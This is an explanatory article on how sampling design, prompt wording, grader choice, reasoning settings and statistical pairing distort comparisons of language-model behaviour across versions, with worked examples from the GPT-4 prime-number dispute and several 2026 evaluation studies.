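# Comparing AI behaviour from few test samples taken at different times

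## How differences in sampling distort comparisons of AI behaviour

Testers measure a language model's behaviour by giving it a set of inputs and counting how often its answers show some trait, such as an error or a refusal. Developers and researchers compare these counts to decide whether a new version of a model behaves better or worse than the old one. The counts depend on the sampling design as well as the model. This design covers which questions the testers ask, how many they ask, when and in what settings they run them, and how they score the answers. If it differs between tests, two versions that behave alike can get different scores, and a real change can look much larger or smaller than it is.

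### The GPT-4 prime-number dispute

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, one of the two OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT. In one test, they asked the model whether a given number was prime and told it to think step by step before answering yes or no. In the first version of the paper, which used 500 numbers, accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

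All 500 numbers in the test were prime. They came from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press, Merrill and colleagues, 2023), which used random primes between 1,000 and 20,000 to elicit wrong answers and study how a model justifies them, here by inventing a factorisation. Having "yes" as the right answer every time did not harm that study, but it makes the set a poor measure of whether a model can tell primes from composites (numbers with factors other than 1 and themselves), because a program scores 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no".

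Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the original study had tested only primes, and they ran the same models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that the number was prime, and the June version almost always said composite. GPT-4's usual answer had flipped, which looks like a collapse in arithmetic when every number tested is prime. GPT-3.5, the older model in the study, had flipped in the opposite direction and so appeared to improve.

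Chen and colleagues then revised their paper, adding to the 500 primes 500 composites drawn at random from all those in the same range. They still found a fall in accuracy, from 84.0% to 51.1%. Their breakdown of the answers lets readers calculate the accuracy on primes and composites separately.

| Numbers in the test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
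| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Random whole numbers from the same range (calculated) | 73% | 89% |

With composites added to balance the set, a program that always gives the same answer scores 50%, whichever answer it gives. The March version scored 84.0% on this set and the June version scored 51.1%. Part of the original finding therefore holds, because the March version distinguished primes from composites to some degree on this task and the June version hardly did.

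What the composites left in place is the dependence on the mix. Nothing about the task dictates that half the numbers should be prime. Only about 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are, and if the testers had drawn numbers at random from that range, the same two sets of rates would have put June ahead by 89% to 73%, as the last row shows. The lead changes hands when primes make up about 24% of the questions. (June's 89% would be no evidence of skill either. A program that always answers "composite" would get the same.)

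Narayanan and Kapoor found that the March version called nearly every composite number prime, yet in the revised paper it got 70% of composites right. The results probably differ because the two teams used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that a model could not succeed by looking at the last digit. More than half of all composites in the range are even, and only about one in twenty passes this filter. The March version could probably identify the easier composites that the filter removed.

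### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor's wider objection was that the study measured behaviour but its readers drew conclusions about capability. A capability is something a model can do under some prompt, while behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt. They argue that a model gets its capabilities mainly from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which it learns from a vast body of text, while fine-tuning, a cheaper stage that developers repeat often, shapes how it responds. If so, capabilities should have stayed roughly constant between March and June while behaviour changed. The division is not absolute, as they acknowledge that fine-tuning can both bring out and suppress a capability.

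The length of the answers supports their reading. Answers averaged 638 characters in the March version and four in the June version, which is only enough for "[No]". Both teams found that the June version had stopped following the instruction to reason step by step. A test cannot show whether a model can do a calculation that it does not attempt.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Chen and colleagues about whether the March version was calculating. Narayanan and Kapoor describe responses in which the model listed all the divisors to check and then wrote, without checking any, that none of them divides the number. Chen and colleagues read the reasoning for eight randomly chosen numbers and judged it mostly sound apart from slips in arithmetic. The transcripts in their appendix partly support each side. For 2647, the model ruled out 2, 3 and 5 by the usual shortcuts (such as adding up the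 digits), then wrote out a quotient for every prime from 7 to 47 and got one of them wrong. For 4323, it wrote that division by 3 gives 1441 "with a remainder" (there is none) and concluded that the number was prime. Eight transcripts are too few to settle the matter. The data establish a large change in behaviour on this prompt, but not a loss of capability.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a change in a model's behaviour can break a working product just as a loss of capability would, so the distinction may matter little to someone whose software depends on the model.

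### What a measured rate depends on

A sentence such as "the model fails 6% of the time" leaves out most of what produced the number. Written in full, a rate looks like this:

$$r = \sum_c D(c)\; q(c;\, m, s, g, t)$$

Here $c$ is a context, meaning everything the model sees before it answers, including the prompt (the request itself), any standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt), earlier turns of the conversation, files and tool results. $D(c)$ is the share of the test that consists of that context. The last factor, $q$, is the probability that the grader $g$, which can be a person, a program or another model, finds the behaviour in the answer of model $m$, run with settings $s$ on date $t$. The measured rate depends on the mix of contexts, the grader, the model, the settings and the date, so two rates may differ even if the model is the same.

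A small change in a prompt's wording can account for most of the measured difference between two versions of a model. In Chen and colleagues' prime-number test, GPT-4's accuracy fell 33 points between March and June when the prompt included an instruction to think step by step, but less than 9 points (59.6% to 51.0%) without it.

The wording of a prompt can even reverse the direction of a measured change. The researchers put 100 sensitive questions to GPT-3.5 and counted direct answers. Asked plainly, it answered 2% in March and 8% in June, so it seemed to have become less strict. When they wrapped each question in a "jailbreak", text designed to get a model to bypass its restrictions, the rate fell from 100% to 96% over the same period.

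The grader mattered most in their 50-problem programming test, where an automatic judge accepted an answer only if it ran unedited and passed the tests. GPT-4's score dropped from 52% for the earlier version to 10% for the June version. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which make code display neatly on a web page, and the judge could not run code with those marks. When the researchers stripped out everything that was not code and graded the same answers again, the score rose from 52% to 70% between versions, so the grading rule determined whether GPT-4 appeared to get worse or better.

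Samples collected under the same model name at different times may come from different models. OpenAI offers some models both under a general name and as snapshots, which are versions with a fixed and usually dated name. According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates*, applications that used the name "gpt-4" were to move automatically to a newer model on 27 June 2023, while those that specified "gpt-4-0314" would keep the March version. A tester who used "gpt-4" before and after that day would have tested two different models. Chen and colleagues avoided this by specifying snapshots. They also published every response, so people can still regrade the answers after the snapshots are shut down. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the June version, after which new responses will be hard to collect because the model will no longer accept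 requests through the standard interface.

The formula includes the date as well as the snapshot because the software and graders around a model can change between tests even when the model doesn't.

### Chance error and mismatch bias

The gap between two measured rates can come from any combination of a real difference between the models, chance error, and bias from sampling them differently.

Chance error comes from having only a sample. A different set of prompts would have given a slightly different count, and so would another run on the same prompts, since most models generate text partly at random. Chen and colleagues measured the variation between runs on a survey of 1,506 opinion questions. Two runs of the March version of GPT-3.5 differed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June version differed on 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of the opinions changed, far more than the randomness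 of either version could explain.

The usual measure of chance error is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the value that an unlimited sample would give. For a rate $p$ from $n$ independent cases it is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

so that four times as many cases halve it. With 500 primes and a rate of 97.6%, the standard error is 0.7 points. The difference between March and June has a standard error of about one point, against a gap of 95. Chance had practically nothing to do with the first prime-number result, and 50,000 more primes would have led readers to the same misunderstanding with greater confidence.

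Mismatch bias comes from the sampling design and stays the same size however many cases the testers run. In an invented example, two versions of a model, A and B, each answer 400 prompts, some about homework and some about medicine, and a grader counts the failures.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Homework prompts | 12 of 300 (4%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| Medical prompts | 12 of 100 (12%) | 36 of 300 (12%) |
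| All prompts | 24 of 400 (6%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

Version B's overall failure rate is 4 points higher, but only because it got three times as many medical prompts, which are harder. The two versions have the same failure rate on homework and the same failure rate on medicine. The standard error of the overall difference is about 1.9 points, so the difference is barely significant by an ordinary test. Ten times as many prompts in the same proportions would reduce the standard error to 0.6 points but leave the 4-point gap, making the difference highly significant.

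### Splitting a gap into rates and mix

Demographers have met this problem for a long time. A country with many old people can have a higher death rate than a younger country even if its people are healthier at every age. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split such a difference exactly into two parts, and it carries over to test results without alteration. Divide the prompts into strata, groups of similar contexts such as homework and medicine. Let $w$ be the share of each stratum $k$ in a version's test and $r$ the failure rate within it. Then

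$$R_B - R_A = \sum_k \frac{w_{Ak}+w_{Bk}}{2}\,(r_{Bk}-r_{Ak}) \;+\; \sum_k \frac{r_{Ak}+r_{Bk}}{2}\,(w_{Bk}-w_{Ak})$$

The first sum is the average mix times the difference in rates. The second is the average rate times the difference in mix. (Multiply out the brackets and the cross terms cancel, which is why nothing is left over.)

In the example, the first sum is zero because neither failure rate changed. In the second sum, homework's share of the prompts fell from 75% to 25% at a failure rate of 4%, which contributes −2 points. Medicine's share rose from 25% to 75% at a failure rate of 12%, which contributes +6 points. The total is +4 points, which is the whole gap.

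Suppose instead that version B had improved on medicine and failed only 24 of its 300 medical prompts, or 8%. Its overall failure rate would be 7%, one point higher than A's. The decomposition gives −2 points for the change in rates and +3 for the change in mix, so the raw comparison would make an improvement look like a decline. The −2 is an average, since the improvement lowers the overall failure rate by 1 point under A's mix of prompts and by 3 under B's. The right figure depends on the target distribution, which is the mix of situations the comparison is meant to cover. The usual fix is to reweight the results to that mix.

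The zero in the first version of the example is an estimate based on groups as small as 100 prompts. Its standard error is about 2.2 points, so the data are compatible with a true difference of 4 points in either direction. The decomposition shows that the mix accounts for the observed rise, but it doesn't show that A and B behave alike.

The decomposition also misses some sampling faults. In the prime-number study, both versions of GPT-4 were tested on the same numbers, so the mix term is zero and the entire fall counts as a difference in rates. In the revised set, the primes contribute −47.6 points and the composites +14.7, for a total of −32.9. The first set did not match the question people wanted to answer, and no formula that uses only the two samples can detect that.

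The result also depends on how the analyst draws the strata. If the medical prompts in one test are mostly about colds and those in the other are mostly about drug interactions, the decomposition will attribute the effect of that difference to the model, because it treats each stratum as uniform. Two real sets of composite numbers differed in this way, as one was full of even numbers and the other had none. If one team had tested the March version on Narayanan and Kapoor's set and another had tested the June version on Chen and colleagues' set, a table with a single row for "composites" would have hidden this difference.

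## Defining the comparison and choosing the prompts

To avoid mismatches like these, testers have to decide which question they want to answer before they collect any data. Most comparisons of AI behaviour are meant to find out which of two models behaves better, whether an update changed a model's behaviour, or whether a test result matches what happens in real use. Each question needs its own target distribution.

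To compare two models, testers need a mix of situations that wasn't chosen to favour either. A hospital that wants a model to answer patients' messages would take its mix from the messages it receives, while a magazine ranking the same models for the general public would need a much wider one. Both could test properly and still rank the models differently. In the same way, the version of GPT-4 that came out ahead depended on the mix of primes and composites.

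People change what they ask once a model changes, so a comparison before and after an update can use the mix of requests from either period. The earlier mix shows how the update affected people who still make the same kinds of requests, and the later mix shows what users meet now. Testers also have to decide whether "the update" means the model alone or the whole product, since a developer may change the system prompt and the tools on the same day.

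When testers ask whether a test predicts real use, the target for comparison is the product's actual traffic over a stated period. That traffic has already happened, so they have to design the test to match it. They need to run the test with the product's own system prompt and tools, and grade the test responses and the real traffic with the same grader.

### The record of the sampling design

A comparison is fair when the two sampling designs differ only in the thing under study. To check this, testers need a written record of each measurement.

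| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Snapshot name, or the exact weights if the testers run the model themselves |
| System prompt | Full text, including anything that other software adds |
| Reasoning setting | Level requested and amount of reasoning that took place |
| Tools | Which tools, which versions, and any limits on their use |
| Temperature (how random the choice of words is) | Value, or the provider's default |
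| Attempts | Answers per prompt, and whether the score is the average, the majority, the best or the worst |
| Grader | Person, program or model snapshot, with its instructions |
| Dates | First and last day of testing |
| Sampling unit | Turn, conversation or agent run (a whole task that a model carries out with tools) |
| Exclusions | Each rule, and how many cases it removed for each model |

The reasoning setting is the hardest of these to hold equal. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and providers let users choose how much effort goes into it. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, put the same 200 questions to OpenAI's Sol and Google's Gemini at low and high effort. With higher effort, Sol's score rose from 59.5% to 74.0% and Gemini's fell from 15.5% to 8.0%, so the gap between them grew from 44 to 66 percentage points.

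Leaving every model at its default effort level does not solve this. In *RT-Safe* (2026), a safety test for agents in simulated real-time environments, the default was the lowest tested level for Sol and the middle level for the other seven models. Whether more effort seems to help also depends on the starting level. Sol's collision count was 36.8 at its default, 28.2 at the middle level and 31.5 at the highest tested level, so the highest level looks better than the default but worse than the middle.

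Requesting a reasoning effort level doesn't guarantee that a model reasons at all. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort used no reasoning tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text) on 96.5% of calls. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that a higher effort level made Claude Opus 5 reason more often, but not more deeply when it did. The amount of reasoning also varies between providers. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, switched on light reasoning in five models and found that the average amount per call ranged from 33 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Switching it on changed 1% to 9% of the models' verdicts.

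Testers who want to isolate the effect of a setting have to change it within one model. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), researchers switched reasoning on and off in 11 models to see whether it harmed a trait they call "warm restraint". None of the 11 got significantly worse with reasoning on, and three got better. Large declines appeared only between separately trained reasoning and chat models, which differ in much more than that setting.

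Some settings cannot be made equal. Madur ran three models at temperature zero but had to leave Claude at its default, because Anthropic's interface did not allow temperature zero with extended reasoning. Others differ without the tester knowing. Huang first reached Gemini 3 Flash through a client program that added context to each request. The model's moral ratings differed from those it gave to direct requests by an average of 0.335 on a scale from −1 to 1.

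If a tester drops refusals, the models or configurations being compared can end up answering different sets of questions. Two of Huang's dilemmas, both about a vet, triggered refusals in some configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 rating requests about them with reasoning off or at low effort, and none of 480 when it had a fixed reasoning allowance. Huang left both dilemmas out of the main analysis for every model, rather than dropping only the refusals.

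An exclusion that suits one study can make the sample unusable for another. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) draws on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, but leaves out those that ended in an immediate refusal and those marked as explicit or as jailbreak attempts. These exclusions make sense for a study of failures that users do not notice, but they make the sample useless for measuring a refusal rate.

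The sampling unit determines what a percentage refers to. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's published safety results for Claude 2. Anthropic collected five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts, or 1.2%, had produced at least one harmful answer. The share of harmful answers, which is closer to what users encounter, could be anywhere from 0.24% (one bad answer for each of the four prompts) to 1.2% (all five bad each time). Longer units give higher rates. If a fault occurred independently in 1% of turns, it would appear in 18% of 20-turn conversations.

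### Where the prompts come from

A developer's records of user conversations come closest to real use of its product, but OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see them because they are private. The conversations were also with an earlier model, so they include too few of the requests that people would make only to a better one. Outside evaluators choose among public collections, benchmarks and their own prompts.

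| Source | What it over-represents |
|---|---|
| Private traffic | Present users of one product and the uses they have already found for it |
| WildChat | Technically minded people and a small group of heavy users |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | People trying out models, often with short or odd requests |
| Benchmarks | Tasks with answers that are easy to score |
| Handwritten prompts | Situations and phrasings that occurred to the writers |
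| Adversarial prompts | Deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave |

WildChat's creators offered free access to OpenAI models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, in return for permission to share the conversations. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), the people who found it there were probably more technical than average, and heavy users make up more of WildChat than of a random sample from Microsoft's Copilot. About 5% of WildChat's 2.6 million users produced nearly half of its 4.7 million conversations. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that nearly 95% of users had only one conversation each, which accounts for about 2.5 million of the total.

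The dataset's version and dates matter too. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) explains that the public form of WildChat-4.8M contains only about 3.2 million conversations because the publishers filtered out toxic ones. A tester studying harmful requests would therefore miss the conversations they need. The later months also contain huge spikes in daily volume, much of it apparently not real conversation, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only the data from before September 2024.

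LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations from April to August 2023, collected on a website where people could chat with one model or compare two. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes the site's users as people who came to evaluate models, and finds more edge cases and ill-defined tasks there than in WildChat. *ShareChat* (2025) reports that user inputs average 70 tokens in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1,993 in WildChat, though a few very long prompts probably account for much of WildChat's average. Conversations in both collections average about two exchanges or fewer, so neither is a good source for testing long conversations.

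WildChat is a usable but imperfect substitute for private traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) that WildChat predicted ChatGPT's failure rates less accurately than OpenAI's own recent data did.

Handwritten prompts give testers the most control but are the least representative of what real users ask. Madur alone wrote all 100 scenarios in the reasoning study, and 15 of them are trolley problems or similar puzzles. The scenarios are suited to their purpose of testing whether a setting changes a model's answers, but they cannot show how often it would change the answers real users get.

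### Measuring the distance between sets of prompts

Kaur measured how much two adversarial benchmarks differ from ordinary use. AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts) test whether a model will comply with harmful requests. Kaur compared their prompts with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M by the words they contain, giving more weight to rare words, and by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. The benchmark prompts' similarity to one another was 0.18 by words and 0.19 by embeddings. Their similarity to the real queries was about a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055.

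On measures that compare whole sets, the two benchmarks were also about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020). This fits poorly with Kaur's claim that the benchmarks cover a narrow and partly redundant region. Whether or not Kaur is right, agreement between the two benchmarks would not show that they represent real use.

Kaur stresses that ordinary chats leave out most real adversarial use. A benchmark of attacks could be far from everyday requests but close to what people send when they attack models or try to misuse them. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this. The distances therefore show that AdvBench and HarmBench cannot substitute for everyday traffic, but not how well the benchmarks represent attacks.

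Real users also differ from one another. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied these differences with a framework called LENS. They divided 479,000 English opening messages from WildChat by date, by type of user (how early and how heavily people used the service) and by place (nine regions, among them California, Moscow and Tokyo). They then created 192 settings, each pairing training prompts from one group with test prompts from another. Of these, 64 were across time, 56 across user groups and 72 across places.

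In each setting they compared 1,000 prompts from each side. Their most sensitive measure, MAUVE, sorts embeddings into clusters and measures how similarly the two sets are spread across them. A score near 1 means the proportions are similar, and a score near 0 means the sets hardly overlap. Random samples from all of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other, while the average was 0.61 between user groups, 0.54 across time and 0.05 between places. Two of their three other measures, based on shared phrases and on how typical one set's prompts were of the other, also showed shifts on average. The third, based on how well a model could predict the text, stayed closer to the random baseline.

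Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three small open models on the mismatched prompts to see how the shift affects performance. They then used GPT-4o to compare the models' answers with those of the same models trained on matching prompts.

| Difference between training and test prompts | MAUVE | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
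| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The mismatched models lost 73% of comparisons overall, which does not mean that their performance fell by 73%. The losses across time may be smaller because of the study's design, in which the better-matched models trained on the earlier months as well as the latest one.

LENS gives good evidence that prompts vary with the date and the people who write them. Its performance results are harder to apply to a comparison of finished models, because Seegmiller and Preum trained a separate model for each set of training prompts. The loss rates therefore do not show how much one unchanged model's score would move from month to month. The size of the measured shift also did not match the size of the loss, since user groups had the smallest shift and almost the largest loss. Testers can use a distance score to detect that two sets of prompts differ, but not to predict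 how much a failure rate will change.

### Wording as part of the sample

A tester has to choose both a question and one of many ways to word it. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of the novelty of models' outputs, replaced its standard prompt with five rewordings and ranked the models again under each one. The rank correlation between pairs of wordings (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. The average score of one model, Mistral Large 4, ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 depending on the wording. Each model gave only ten responses per wording, so some of this variation is due to chance.

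Other tasks are less sensitive to wording. Madur asked five models about ten moral scenarios in two phrasings each, and every model gave the same verdict for both phrasings on at least nine of the ten. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) cites several studies in which paraphrases changed individual answers while overall accuracy and rough rankings held steady. Testers can only find out how sensitive their own task is by varying the wording.

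In multi-prompt evaluation, testers ask each question in several wordings and report the spread of results as well as the average. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes three figures: a strict one that counts only consistent success, the expected accuracy across wordings, and a "latent capability" that gives credit for any success. As testers add wordings, the strict figure can only fall or stay the same, while latent capability can only rise or stay the same, so a fair comparison between two models needs the same number of wordings for each. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that the share of questions with a single consistent answer fell steadily as researchers added up to five paraphrases. Adding paraphrases could not have raised that share, so only the size of the fall is informative.

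If the grader is a model, its instructions can also be worded in different ways. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines 50 versions of such instructions to see which features are associated with closer agreement between grading models.

### Huang's crossed design

Averaging over wordings dilutes the effect of any one of them but doesn't show which feature of the wording causes the effect. To find out, testers can use a crossed design, varying each feature separately and running all the combinations. Huang did this with 20 moral dilemmas and ten models in 23 configurations, totalling 1.35 million trials.

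Each dilemma includes a course of action that does harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good. Huang asked the models whether they approved of a course and, in a separate call, whether they opposed it. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a model endorses the course when the question is about approval (by answering "yes"), and $p_O$ the probability that it endorses the same course when the question is about opposition (by answering "no"). Then

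$$z = p_A + p_O - 1, \qquad d = p_A - p_O$$

Here $z$ estimates the model's stance, from −1 for complete rejection to 1 for complete support, and $d$ measures the pull of the answer format. A model that answers "no" to everything has $p_A = 0$ and $p_O = 1$, so $z = 0$ and $d = −1$. A tester would conclude that this model firmly rejects the course if they asked only about approval, and that it firmly supports the course if they asked only about opposition.

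The pull can come from the word "no" or from its place, since "no" stands last in the instruction to answer "yes or no". Huang therefore ran both questions with the options in both orders. With $d_{yf}$ for the pull when "yes" comes first and $d_{nf}$ for the pull when "no" comes first,

$$b_{\text{word}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{yf} + d_{nf}), \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{yf} - d_{nf})$$

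Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had a pull of −0.91 when "yes" came first, the largest in the study. This was made up of −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for the position, which implies a pull of −0.49 when "no" came first. The model favoured the word "no" and, less strongly, whichever option came last.

Varying a third feature, the answer label, separates a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for the verdict it expresses. Huang let "A" stand for "yes" and "B" for "no", then swapped them, and crossed this with the question's polarity and the order of the options to get eight combinations. Balancing all three isolates any preference for the affirmative verdict itself. GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning off showed almost no preference in the ordinary yes/no test (−0.08) but a preference of +0.42 for the affirmative verdict, so a tester who only balanced approval against opposition would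 have judged it unbiased.

That result depends on how the tester reverses the question. Huang's main test changed only the word "approve" to "oppose". When Huang instead replaced the whole question with one about the opposite course of action, Luna's preference shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, with margins of error that included zero.

A comparison can therefore be unfair even when both models get the same wording. If only one model tends to answer "no", asking whether they approve of something will produce a gap even if they hold the same stance. Using a balanced set of question forms cancels out much of that gap.

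### Why paraphrases do not count as new questions

Huang's margins of error are based on a sample of at most 18 dilemmas rather than 1.35 million trials, because the results are meant to describe how a model handles such dilemmas, and a thousand more calls about one dilemma add no information about the others. Repeating a prompt word for word added especially little information. In the typical configuration, chance variation between repeats made up only about 10% of the variation between forms of the rating question, and 40% of the repeated rating prompts got identical answers.

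Survey statisticians describe this loss of information with the design effect, which Kaur applies to AI tests. If each question appears in $m$ wordings and the results for the same question have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ prompts are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. This is their effective sample size. In an invented test with 20 questions in 25 wordings each, the 500 prompts are worth 147 if the correlation is 0.1 and 38 if it is 0.5. For a failure rate of 10%, the second case means a standard error of 4.8 points, where the simple formula for 500 prompts gives 1.3. More wordings would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of questions divided by $\rho$, which here is 40.

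With a fixed number of prompts, the denominator is smallest when $m = 1$. Testers who can easily find more questions should therefore ask each one once and vary the wording from question to question. Using several wordings per question makes sense when good questions are scarce, as with Huang's dilemmas, or when the study is about the effect of wording.

An instruction that accompanies every question, such as "think step by step", can shift all the answers at once, and adding more questions will not average that shift out. Testers can draw several versions of the instruction, assign them to questions at random, and use the same assignment for both models.

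### Dividing a small budget among strata

Once testers have a target distribution, they can divide it into strata and decide how many prompts to take from each. Suppose stratum $k$ makes up a share $W_k$ of the target and has a failure rate $r_k$, measured on $n_k$ independent prompts. The overall rate and its standard error are

$$R = \sum_k W_k r_k, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{W_k^2\, r_k(1-r_k)}{n_k}}$$

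Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the prompts as it has of the target. The most precise overall rate comes from Jerzy Neyman's 1934 allocation, which makes $n_k$ proportional to $W_k\sqrt{r_k(1-r_k)}$ and so moves prompts towards strata where results vary more. A small stratum that matters for its own sake needs more prompts than either method would give it.

The following invented example divides 400 prompts for an assistant that gets questions about homework, medicine and personal crises.

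| | Share of use | Assumed failure rate | Proportional | Neyman | Extra for crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 70% | 4% | 280 | 230 | 200 |
| Medicine | 25% | 12% | 100 | 136 | 100 |
| Personal crises | 5% | 20% | 20 | 34 | 100 |
| Standard error, overall rate | | | 1.24 points | 1.19 points | 1.28 points |
| Standard error, crisis rate | | | 8.9 points | 6.9 points | 4.0 points |

Moving 80 prompts from homework to crises cuts the error on the crisis rate by more than half and adds only 0.04 points to the error on the overall rate. The overall rate must then be weighted, because with the extra crisis prompts a plain count would give 40 failures in 400, or 10%, while the weighted rate is 6.8%.

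Neyman's allocation gains little here and relies on failure rates that testers do not know in advance. A small trial run can supply rough estimates, but if a stratum has no failures in ten trial prompts, the method would then assign it no prompts in the main test. A sensible default for a small budget is proportional allocation, with a minimum number of prompts for each stratum that the testers want to report separately. If costs differ widely, as between a single answer and a long agent run, they can also divide each stratum's number by the square root of its cost per case and rescale to fit the budget.

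Both models should get the same allocation, and the testers should set it before they see the main results. If they keep adding prompts wherever the new model looks bad and stop once the difference is significant, they will too often mistake chance differences for real ones.

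## Comparing two models on the same prompts with few samples

The simplest way to give two models the same allocation is to give them the same prompts. Then neither model can score better by getting easier questions, and the mix term in Kitagawa's decomposition is zero. Sharing prompts usually reduces chance error too, because the models often fail on the same prompts. If the sample contains too many hard prompts, both failure rates rise, but the gap between them changes much less.

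Sharing prompts does nothing to make them representative, as the 500 primes showed.

### Paired and unpaired standard errors

In a hypothetical test, versions A and B answer the same 400 prompts, and a grader marks each answer pass or fail.

| | B fails | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 16 | 8 | 24 (6%) |
| A passes | 20 | 356 | 376 |
| Total | 36 (9%) | 364 | 400 |

B's failure rate is 3 points higher. A tester who had only the two totals would have to treat them as separate samples and combine their standard errors:

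$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2} = \sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{400} + \frac{0.09 \times 0.91}{400}} = 1.86 \text{ points}$$

In a paired comparison, the tester takes the difference prompt by prompt. Let $d_i$ be 1 if only B fails on prompt $i$, −1 if only A fails, and 0 if both do the same. The average $\bar d$ is the 3-point gap, and its standard error is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2} = 1.31 \text{ points}$$

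The 372 prompts on which A and B agree add almost nothing to the sum. The 95% confidence interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points with pairing and from −0.6 to 6.6 without it. The difference is significant only with pairing, although both analyses use the same answers.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the relation between the two:

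$$SE_{\text{paired}}^2 = SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A SE_B$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the models' scores, which is 0.51 in the example. Pairing doesn't reduce noise if the scores are uncorrelated, and it adds noise if the correlation is negative. The gain can be modest in practice. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 shared questions. Pairing cut the standard error of the difference between two models' scores from about 1.6 points to 1.3, and five of the 15 differences were significant with or without pairing.

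Both formulas assume that the prompts are independent. If they come in related groups, such as several wordings of one question, Miller adds up the deviations within each group $c$ before squaring them:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

Deviations in the same direction then add up, and deviations in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the 400 invented prompts were 100 questions in four wordings each, and the differences for wordings of the same question had a correlation of 0.3. The paired standard error would grow from 1.31 to 1.81 points, and the 3-point gap would no longer be significant. Miller calculated clustered standard errors for single models' scores on three real tests. They were 1.1 times the simple ones on RACE-H, 1.9 times on MGSM and three times on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

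### What repeated answers can reduce

A tester with few prompts can ask each one several times. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise that this removes from the noise that it leaves. Prediction variance comes from a model giving different answers to the same prompt. Data variance comes from having drawn these prompts and not others. For the difference between two models that each answer every prompt $K$ times,

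$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{data}} + \frac{V_{\text{prediction}}}{K}\right)$$

$V_{\text{data}}$ is the variance across prompts of the gap between the two models' true failure probabilities. $V_{\text{prediction}}$ is the variance of the answers around those probabilities, averaged over prompts and summed over the two models. Sampling more answers per prompt shrinks only the prediction term, while adding prompts shrinks both.

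Suppose two thirds of the variance in the invented example were prediction variance. Four answers per prompt from each version would cut the standard error from 1.31 to 0.93 points, and no number of repeats could bring it below 0.76. Using 1,600 different prompts, with one answer to each from each version, would require the same number of answers and cut it to 0.66. Repeats make sense when good prompts are scarce or expensive to write.

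A tester needs at least two answers per prompt to estimate data variance and prediction noise separately. The spread of the prompt averages overstates data variance because it still contains some prediction noise, so Wang subtracts an estimate of that noise. In a check with five answers per question, leaving out this correction made the estimate wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

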